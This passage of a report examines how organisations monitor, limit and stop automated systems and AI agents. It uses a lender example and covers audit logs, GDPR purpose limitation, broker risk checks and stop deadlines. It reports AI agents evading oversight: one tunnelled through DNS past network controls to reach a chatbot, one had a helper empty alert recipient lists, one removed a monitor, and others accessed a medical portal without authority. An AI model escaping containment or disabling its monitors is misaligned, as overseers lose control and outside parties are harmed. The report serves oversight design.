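Nian and colleagues also grade how well a record resists alteration. At the lowest level, anyone with access can change an entry without leaving a trace. At the next, the system can add entries but not delete or reorder them. Above that, each entry contains a code calculated from the one before, so a changed entry no longer matches the code in the next. At the highest level, a signature lets an outsider check the records without trusting the system that produced them. In their tests, checking each action before it ran and keeping a tamper-evident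 record added a median of 8.3 milliseconds, so speed is not a good reason to keep weaker records.

Companies can collect better evidence without using it to look for harm. Tallam's design lets them send audit records to the security and engineering platforms they already own. Audit records and engineering logs can therefore appear on the same screen, and a visitor couldn't tell by looking at it whether anyone was using them to look for harm.

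### Compliance logs and usage analytics

AI vendors offer business customers separate products for monitoring and productivity. In August 2025, for example, Anthropic introduced analytics for Claude Code that show how many lines of its code a customer's staff accept and how often they accept its suggestions. At the same time it introduced a Compliance API, which lets a customer's software fetch usage data and conversation content to check them against the customer's policies.

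Managers can use the analytics to judge whether the tool is worth its price. The compliance feed contains the evidence needed to look for harm, but the customer has to search it. To pass the other tests, the customer would also need to decide what counts as a violation, who is told about one and who can withdraw an employee's or agent's access.

A usage figure can also be a warning. If the share of code suggestions that a team accepts rises from 40% to 95% in a month, it looks like success on a productivity dashboard, but the team may have stopped reading the code. The organisation would have to check the accepted code to find out, because the acceptance rate can't show whether the team is reading it, just as a loan officer's override rate can't show whether she overrides the right decisions.

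### An engineering observability platform

Observability platforms collect logs and measurements from software so engineers can find and repair faults. TechTarget's *Datadog shops* reports on companies that described using one such platform, Datadog, at a conference in June 2026. Krafton, a video game publisher, said that its average time to detect an incident had fallen from 8.8 minutes to 1.6, and its average repair time from 53.5 minutes to 10.3.

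Krafton also counted 107 incidents in 2024 and 24 so far in 2026. At that rate it would have about 54 by the end of the year, roughly half the 2024 count. These are the company's own figures, without a comparison group, and Krafton's engineer credited its whole incident-response process, not AI tools. Even so, an organisation would want to know the same response times for harmful decisions.

This kind of monitoring directly reduces the harm caused by outages. Getswish, which runs a Swedish payment app, rebuilt its incident management after a 2021 outage that the press reported before the company's IT contractor knew about it. A faster repair helps people who can't pay for food or a train ticket while an app is down. But an observability platform usually detects software that has stopped working as intended, so it could miss a failure like the lender's, whose software was fast and produced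 no errors on the day it wrongly refused 60 people.

Engineers also have good reasons to keep less than an auditor would want. US Bank sends some of its logs to cheaper storage instead of Datadog, and built a tool that lets each application's team turn on detailed logs in Datadog when they need them. This is sensible for finding faults, but if these logs were the only record of harmful decisions, the team being audited would be choosing what the auditor could easily see.

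### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

Some measures of productivity also inform judgements of risk. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed three sets of figures: how much AI research and development AI does itself, how well people oversee AI agents' actions, and how the company divides its computing power.

The R&D Automation Index belongs to the first set. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic built it by examining internal work records, including Slack messages, and rating them on a scale that the research organisation Epoch AI developed. The scale runs from AL0, where AI isn't involved, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. At AL4, where AI "leads", it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude reached AL4 in 26% of the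 work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, and reached AL5 in none of it.

By the first test this is a productivity measure, because the 26% figure gives the share of work that Claude leads and doesn't identify harmful actions. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic nevertheless designed it to track AI's growing role in developing AI, not ordinary workplace automation. The company thinks this role could speed up progress and make increasingly capable systems harder to understand or control.

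The index is only a rough guide to that risk because it measures the share of work Claude does, not how much faster research goes. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go about 1.35 times as fast. The real figure could be higher, because Claude also helps with most of the other work, or lower, because supervising it takes time. AI also changes which work people choose to do. A reader commented on Redwood Research's blog that writing all the code by hand is far more expensive than having AI write it, so programmers without AI, even much faster ones, would write less code and do more of other things.

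Anthropic also acknowledges that there is no standard method for such measurements and that using AI to evaluate AI's work carries risks. A model that tended to overstate its own contribution would raise the index without any change in how the company works.

The oversight figures describe something much closer to a search for harm. Mint reports that about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August, and that a monitor checked all their actions before they took effect. The monitor blocked about one in 47,000 of the more than a billion decisions made that month, which is at least 21,000 blocks, or nearly 700 a day. A second system examines transcripts afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 a week for more automated review. About 50 of those reach a person.

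Unlike the index, the monitor can block actions. But people see only one in 2,000 of the flagged transcripts, so the result depends heavily on the automated review between flagging and human review. As with OpenAI's alerts, the number of blocks doesn't show how many harmful actions got through.

A measure of research speed can help stop a system if a company writes it into a safety policy. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, describes a threshold based on research speed in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing severe risks from its models. Anthropic meets the threshold when it observes or expects progress in AI capabilities at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause.

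Anthropic said in a filing for its planned stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR, thinks it already has. She based her view on METR's assessment of Anthropic, in which she took no part. An outsider and the company can therefore disagree about whether a figure has crossed the threshold, and someone needs the authority to decide.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also shows the limits of independence. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, and was allowed to disclose that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said this evidence could help other AI developers. Readers know that an outsider has seen the evidence, but they can't check how well it supports the conclusions. Much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations,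 and researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about how to combine it.

### What data protection law allows

The law limits how organisations can reuse logs that contain information about people. The purpose limitation principle in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires an organisation to collect personal data for specified, explicit and legitimate purposes, and forbids later processing that is incompatible with those purposes. To judge whether a new purpose is compatible, the organisation considers how closely it relates to the original one, the context in which it collected the data, how sensitive the data are, what could happen to the people concerned and which safeguards exist.

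Suppose the lender records which loan officer overrides each refusal, so that it can detect favours to friends. A manager then wants to use the same entries to find out who starts work late. In its guide to the security of personal data, the French data protection regulator, CNIL, tells organisations to use security logs only to ensure that people use the computer system properly. It gives counting employees' hours as an example of misuse. It also advises keeping logs out of reach of the people whose activity they record, which supports the test of independence.

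Purpose limitation can make monitoring more effective as well as protect staff. Waiving penalties encourages pilots to report near misses in a similar way. A loan officer who expects her error reports to count against her in a pay review has a reason to stop writing them.

The rule can also make it harder to search for harm. A company that collected usage data only to calculate bills may have to justify searching it for misconduct. The UK regulator's 2011 code on employment data, since replaced, allowed employers to reuse monitoring data if the data revealed activity that no employer could reasonably be expected to ignore. An organisation can avoid much of the difficulty by listing the search for harm as a purpose from the start and telling staff about it.

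Deciding how long to keep records is harder. The GDPR allows an organisation to keep personal data only for as long as its purposes require, but a refused applicant may take years to discover that many others were refused too. A clear purpose helps here too, because the lender can justify keeping the records that an investigation would need and delete those that only measured how fast its staff worked.

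The GDPR, including its purpose limitation principle, doesn't apply to an AI agent's log that contains no information about an identifiable person. The principle restricts how organisations use records but doesn't require anyone to look for harm.

### When the productivity tool causes the harm

The EU's Platform Work Directive (2024) goes further for people who find work through apps, such as delivery riders. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law. It bars platforms from processing some kinds of data about workers, including their emotional state and private conversations. At least every two years, platforms must also evaluate how decisions by their automated monitoring and decision-making systems affect workers. The people who carry out these evaluations need the authority to override those decisions, and only a person may decide to suspend or close a worker's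 account.

DIER, Malta's Department for Industrial and Employment Relations, describes similar duties for employers. They must regularly evaluate the effects of individual automated decisions and have enough staff to do so. They must also check whether the automated systems increase the risk of accidents or put undue pressure on workers' physical and mental health.

Under these rules, the tool that measures productivity is itself a possible source of harm. For example, a delivery app might time every trip and give fewer jobs to slow riders. A manager uses the times to identify slow riders, but a safety officer could use the same times to check whether the app sets a pace that riders can meet only by running red lights. The safety officer would also need accident reports and the power to change the pace.

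### What surveys of practice can show

Companies with a cost dashboard and companies that look for harm will both answer "yes" when surveyed on whether they monitor their AI agents. Researchers learn little from that answer unless they also ask what each company looks for and who can act on the result.

Staff surveys have a similar weakness. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, which relied partly on a survey of how employees used its models, and concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. It criticised the sample size, the framing of the questions and how finely they distinguished between answers. It also cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. People may find a tool useful without knowing how much faster it makes them, and they are even less likely to know about undetected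 harm.

Inspecting the software avoids some of these problems. Nian and colleagues surveyed approaches to recording or controlling agents' actions and found that only two made tampering with the records detectable. They also counted 617 security findings in six prominent open-source agent projects, a number they treat as a lower bound. These results show that the means of keeping good evidence are often missing, but they don't measure how many organisations monitor agents or how often those organisations find harm.

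Logs can also make it hard to tell agents from people. Tallam points out that when a person delegates a task to one agent and that agent delegates it to another, existing access systems typically record only the most recent caller, not the person. If an agent works through an employee's account, the log may instead show only the employee. An investigator could then blame the employee for something the agent did, and a count of agents' mistakes would leave it out.

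A survey would be more useful if respondents could look up the answers. Its questions could cover what share of agents' actions someone examined last month, whether the records distinguish agents' actions from those of the people whose accounts they use, who can stop an agent, and when that person last did so.

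## What has to be added to records

Besides keeping records, an organisation needs a named person who has the authority to stop its software. Other measures block a harmful decision before it takes effect, or find and repair the damage afterwards.

### Limits that act before the decision

A limit blocks actions that break a rule set in advance. The SEC's market access rule, adopted in 2010, is a well-developed example. It applies to brokers that trade directly on US exchanges or let customers do so. Their systems must check orders before they reach the market and reject any that would exceed a preset credit or capital threshold, fall outside sensible limits on price or size, or look like duplicates. The broker must control these checks itself and review them regularly, and its chief executive must certify them every year.

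Suppose a broker gives a customer a limit of $5 million. The customer's software has placed $4.8 million of orders when a fault makes it send another for $300,000. The broker's check adds the two amounts, gets $5.1 million and rejects the order. Nobody has to recognise the fault or take time to respond to it. A limit is therefore useful against harm that is fast or hard to recognise, where monitoring is weakest.

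Knight Capital had a $2 million limit on one account, but nothing enforced it. Its unwanted positions grew by about $2.5 million a second on average, so a limit that blocked orders could have halted the software almost at once. The SEC found that Knight had broken the market access rule, and Knight paid a $12 million penalty. The case is good evidence of what an enforced limit could have done, but we can't infer from it how many accidents the rule has prevented elsewhere.

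A low limit rejects legitimate orders and can leave a customer with half of a trade, while a high one blocks almost nothing, so someone has to keep adjusting the limit as the business changes.

For AI agents, the equivalent is a narrow set of permissions. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) reviews 89 sources and argues that a system should check an agent's authority every time it tries to use a tool, instead of trusting it for the whole task. The check would establish whom the agent is acting for, what that person delegated to it, and whether the action falls within that delegation. The lender's agent could then email an applicant's employer and read her bank statements, but not email her landlord or move her money.

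Actions that are each permitted can add up to harm. An agent allowed to refund up to £50 at a time could make 1,000 refunds and lose £50,000. Surapani and colleagues say the main unsolved problems in this field are limits on totals and enforcement at the moment an agent acts. Brokers have had to enforce limits on totals for more than a decade, but they can count in dollars. Setting a limit is harder for an agent that might reveal a secret through many harmless-looking messages.

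*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) tested four widely used open-source agents that run in an environment the user controls, and found that several protections failed against attackers with modest abilities. In all four agents, the code that controlled file access ran with the same privileges as the code that processed incoming messages, so an attacker who took over the message handling might also get past the file controls. Security advice in an agent's instructions is even weaker protection, because later text can lead the model to ignore it. Pirch and colleagues think that established techniques from operating systems could fix many of these weaknesses. For now, using these agents safely takes detailed knowledge and careful configuration, which many organisations would have to pay for.

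Another AI model can also do the checking. OpenAI's auto-review feature has a model read any tool call that needs elevated permissions, then block it or ask the user to confirm. According to OpenAI's technical report on the July break-in, this reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested in preliminary experiments. That is promising, but a single action the reviewer misses may be enough for an agent to reach the internet.

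### Authority, a deadline and a default

Some harmful actions will get past every limit, and someone then has to stop the system while it is running. The case reports describe staff who saw accurate warnings and let the system carry on. Three additions address this failure. First, a named person has the authority to stop the system without asking a manager. Second, a deadline limits how long that person can investigate before acting. Third, the system stops by default if the deadline passes or nobody answers.

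A deadline for responding to alerts, combined with a default that stops the system if nobody responds, limits the response delay for any harm the monitor detects. If the monitor raises an alert within 10 minutes and the duty manager has 20 minutes to dismiss it, the system stops after 30 minutes at most, even if she is asleep. Without the default, it could run until morning. An organisation can compare the 30 minutes with the critical time for each kind of harm, and use a blocking check where 30 minutes is too long. The automatic trip at a fuel depot is a default of this kind, because it stops the flow when the operator has not.

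The most predictable cost is staff. Covering one post day and night takes about five people, allowing for holidays and illness. They also need practice, because a person who has never stopped the system may not know how to do it quickly.

### OpenAI's plan of August 2026

OpenAI's plan after the July break-in includes versions of all three. OpenAI aims for its monitors to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes after worrying activity appears. The most severe alerts page staff at any hour, and those staff can end the experiment. If they can't conclusively establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

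This rule requires staff to justify continuing. The staff who let the test run continue on 27 June would have had to pause it if the alert had been rated severe. The severity rating matters a great deal because a real problem with a low rating may never trigger the deadline.

In August, OpenAI was still working on a system to terminate evaluations by default when paged staff didn't respond within a short time. It was also building tools to halt runs by type of agent or test, so that responders wouldn't have to find them one by one.

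In the technical report, OpenAI also commits to clarifying who may pause or end activity, isolate systems, notify outsiders and approve a restart. Control over restarts could have helped in July, when tests resumed two days after staff found that agents had taken over the package store.

The two 30-minute periods add up to an hour, not counting the time before the monitor detects anything. An agent could copy a great deal of private data in that hour, so the plan relies on prevention for the fastest harms. High-risk runs get no direct or indirect route to the live internet, and two separate layers of network controls are meant to enforce this.

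### The incident of 20 September

Less than four weeks after OpenAI published the plan, an agent in training got around the network controls. Its task was to identify who wrote a blog post. When its searches failed, it tried to contact a public chatbot, but a network control blocked the request. The agent then found that the environment's DNS resolver, which translates website names into numerical addresses, could reach the internet, and used it to pass questions to the chatbot.

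Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that the agent tested the route by asking for the capital of France. After it got the right answer, it sent 18 more questions. Fourteen contained clues about the author, and in four it asked for ways to search the web, fetch websites or open a wider connection.

*Un agente de IA de OpenAI burló el aislamiento del entorno*, an article on the Spanish technology site Teknofilo, gives clock times from OpenAI's account. The row for 10:35 is a calculation that applies the August rule from when a person began the review.

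| Time | Event | Minutes since first outside answer |
|---|---|---|
| 9:50 | The agent receives its first answer from outside | 0 |
| 10:02 | A monitor raises a top-priority alert | 12 |
| 10:05 | A person confirms that they are reviewing it | 15 |
| 10:35 | Deadline for a pause under the August rule | 45 |
| 12:34 | Staff stop the run by hand | 164 |

Detection was well within the 30-minute goal and much faster than in July, when OpenAI took 11 days to notice that its agents had reached the internet. But the response was about two hours late. If staff had paused the run at 10:35, it would have continued for just over a quarter as long after the first outside answer.

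Business Standard reports that the run should have stopped automatically, and that there was confusion about whether anyone should have stopped it because it didn't. With any automatic stop, staff who expect dangerous runs to stop by themselves may assume that a run is safe because it is still going.

The automatic termination that OpenAI described in August was for pages that nobody answered, but someone answered this one within three minutes. A stronger default would stop the run at the deadline unless a person had cleared the alert, even if someone had answered the page and was still deciding what to do.

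The monitoring also had gaps. According to Teknofilo, OpenAI logged the DNS queries, but a detector for such traffic didn't cover this environment. Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*, a Romanian news report, says that OpenAI later found other cases in which agents had reached outside services through DNS, and that its monitoring had not given all of them the expected severity rating. In some cases, the monitoring treated an agent as contained because it had obtained no useful information, even though its request had got out. Those errors could keep the person with the authority to stop a real escape from learning about it.

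Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, concludes that the steps OpenAI took after July were insufficient. This seems right for the network controls and the stopping procedure, though the harm was small and OpenAI called the incident much less severe than some earlier ones. Kahn also reports that the research firm Transluce AI found evidence that an OpenAI agent may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange the same weekend, on 19 and 20 September.

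OpenAI paused training of its most capable models and resumed on 1 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the company improved its monitoring and shutdown systems during the pause. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes stronger containment, including offline environments, and tests in which the company's strongest models tried to break out. Agents found several ways to escape and reach the internet, and OpenAI made repairs. The company says it found no route that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors.

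These tests are useful evidence about containment and detection. The stop was the step that failed most clearly on 20 September, and a timed drill in which staff have to halt a run after an unexpected alert would test it better.

### Protecting the records and sampling them

Tamper-resistant storage, of the kinds Nian and colleagues graded, addresses the risk that a system, or a person with something to hide, will alter the evidence. It works best if a separate administrator controls it.

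The monitor's own settings need the same protection. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026) describes an agent at OpenAI that had its helper agent empty the lists of people who receive alerts. The monitor kept recording its findings, but nobody received them. This run did not stop automatically, and neither did another in which an agent removed a monitor. OpenAI now plans to terminate any type of work that lacks adequate monitoring.

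Secure storage takes little computing time, but a permanent archive makes it harder to delete personal data that the organisation no longer needs. It also preserves false entries, so if the lender's log records a blank as a zero, the zero will stay in the archive permanently.

Random sampling can reveal problems that a monitor can't recognise. Staff examine a random sample of the decisions that raised no alert, as OpenAI does with transcripts that its first filter clears. If they find no harm in n decisions, and would have recognised any, they can be 95% confident that the rate of harm among decisions that raised no alert is below about 3/n, which is 1% for a sample of 300.

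Sampling is a poor way to find rare harms. If 10 decisions in a million are harmful, staff would have to examine about 300,000 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. Sampling works much better for common faults like the lender's, especially if staff sample from the group of decisions where the fault appears. During the fault, the lender refuses 860 people a day, 60 of them wrongly. A random sample of 40 from the day's 2,000 decisions has a 70% chance of including at least one wrong refusal. If staff draw all 40 from the refusals, the chance rises to 94%.

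Because the error doesn't appear in the log, staff would also have to phone the applicants. Forty 15-minute calls a day would take ten hours of staff time.

### Correcting the cause and repairing the harm

Reversing a bad decision does not fix the fault that produced it. After the September incident, OpenAI added blocks at two independent layers, either of which would have prevented the agent's access, and restricted the domains the environment could look up. It also decided not to resume training that model, even though the training process had correctly penalised the behaviour. Abandoning a model can waste a lot of expensive computing, which is one reason an organisation may prefer a narrow repair, like the one Knight made after its smaller loss in 2011.

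Appeals and compensation help people whom every earlier measure failed to protect. An appeal lets someone who knows the facts challenge the decision, so it can also reveal faults that the monitor missed. The GDPR gives people a limited right to appeal fully automated decisions that seriously affect them. They can demand human review and contest the result if the decision was allowed because of a contract or their consent.

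People can appeal only if they know something happened to them. Mediafax reports that an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian medical services portal on 18 June. OpenAI identified the incident on 11 August, during a review of its models' activity, and told the Australian government on 10 September. The records made it possible to notify the government, but the government learned of the access 84 days after it happened and 30 days after OpenAI had found it. The Tribune reports that OpenAI has informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity.

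An appeal also needs evidence from outside the disputed record. Horizon's sub-postmasters mostly lacked such evidence, but a reviewer at the lender could ask the applicant for a payslip.

Compensation is expensive, and money can't always replace what a person lost. But the expense gives the organisation a financial reason to prevent the next harm.

### Three objections

People who run these systems often object that blocking checks slow useful work. OpenAI acknowledges in *Managing frontier AI risk* that its new safety requirements slow the release of models. The delay depends mostly on who does the checking. Software can check an action in milliseconds, as in Nian and colleagues' tests, while a person might need ten minutes. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions a day, 50 of which can't be undone. A person would need about 1,700 hours to approve every action, but just over eight to approve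 the 50. Requiring human approval only for those actions answers most of the objection for ordinary work, but it is a less convincing answer when an organisation can't tell in advance which actions can't be undone, as with an agent that explores an unfamiliar computer system.

False alarms raise a different difficulty, because each one could halt a valuable system for nothing. Whether automatic stopping is worthwhile depends on the cost of a stop, the harm it would prevent if the alert is real, and the probability that the alert is real. A stop pays on average when

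probability that the alert is real × harm prevented > cost of the stop

If a stop costs £500 and a real incident would cause £1 million of further harm, stopping is worthwhile if at least one alert in 2,000 is real. If the incident would cause £20,000 of harm, at least one alert in 40 must be real. In the earlier example of a million decisions a day, fewer than 1% of alerts were real, so automatic stopping would be right only for the larger harm.

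An organisation can make stopping less disruptive by pausing a task so that it can resume later, or by cutting off the network while the computation continues. OpenAI's 30 minutes of investigation is another compromise, because staff can dismiss obvious false alarms before anything stops. But stopping isn't always safe. If software that pays benefits halts on payday, people may go hungry. In such cases, the default should be a simpler backup, like repeating last month's payment, until someone has checked the new decision.

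The third objection is that human approval becomes routine. The research that Green reviewed supports this objection, and no reply removes the problem entirely. Organisations can reduce the problem by having software enforce the simple limits, so that people see only a few requests, and by treating silence as a refusal. They can also plant harmful requests and count how many the approver rejects.

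A test with planted requests needs to be fairly large. If an approver rejects 12 of 20 planted requests, the best estimate of her detection rate is 60%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 81%. Until an organisation has measured its own approvers' detection rate, it has little basis for removing another safeguard on the grounds that a person approves each decision.

### Which measure changes which factor

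Blocking checks reduce the amount of harm that monitoring has to deal with, so they act before any of the four factors in the multiplication model (coverage, detection, response in time and effectiveness). The other measures change one or more of those factors. The table shows what each measure would change at the lender.

| Measure at the lender | What it changes | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Send incomplete applications to a loan officer | The number of wrong refusals, before monitoring begins | About 17 hours of staff time a day |
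| Count the day's refusals and hold the letters if there are more than 850 | Coverage and detection | An occasional day's delay for no reason |
| Store a blank as a blank | Detection | A change to the database |
| Telephone 40 randomly chosen refused applicants | Detection | About ten hours of staff time a day |
| Give a named manager the power to hold letters, and hold them until she clears the alert | Response in time | A manager on duty every working day |
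| Keep the log where the software team can't alter it | Prevents a fall in coverage or detection | Storage and a separate administrator |
| Reopen files, hear appeals and pay compensation | Effectiveness | Staff time and payments |

The lender normally refuses about 800 of its 2,000 applicants a day. If daily refusals vary only by chance, they will exceed the limit of 850 on roughly one normal day in 90. During the fault, the average is 860, so refusals exceed the limit on about 67% of days. Real variation would be larger, so the lender would have to accept more false alarms or raise the limit.

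Suppose the letters go out unless the manager holds them, and the manager does so in time on a quarter of the days when the count passes the limit. If holding the letters and reopening the files removes 90% of the harm, the lender averts about 15% of the harm on the first day of the fault (1 × 0.67 × 0.25 × 0.9). If the software instead holds the letters by default and this works 95% of the time, the share rises to 57% with the same log and alert.

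Sending incomplete applications to a loan officer works even better. If she wrongly refuses one in ten of the 60 people, six wrong refusals a day remain. The limit of 850 is almost useless for detecting them, because six extra refusals are too few to stand out from the normal variation. Making 40 telephone calls a day would find a wrong refusal only about every three or four days, so those six people depend mainly on an appeal.

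But the lender would have had to foresee the trouble with blank answers to write that rule in time. The limit on refusals would catch that trouble, a fault in the credit scores, or any other problem that raised the number of refusals enough, even if nobody at the lender had foreseen it.
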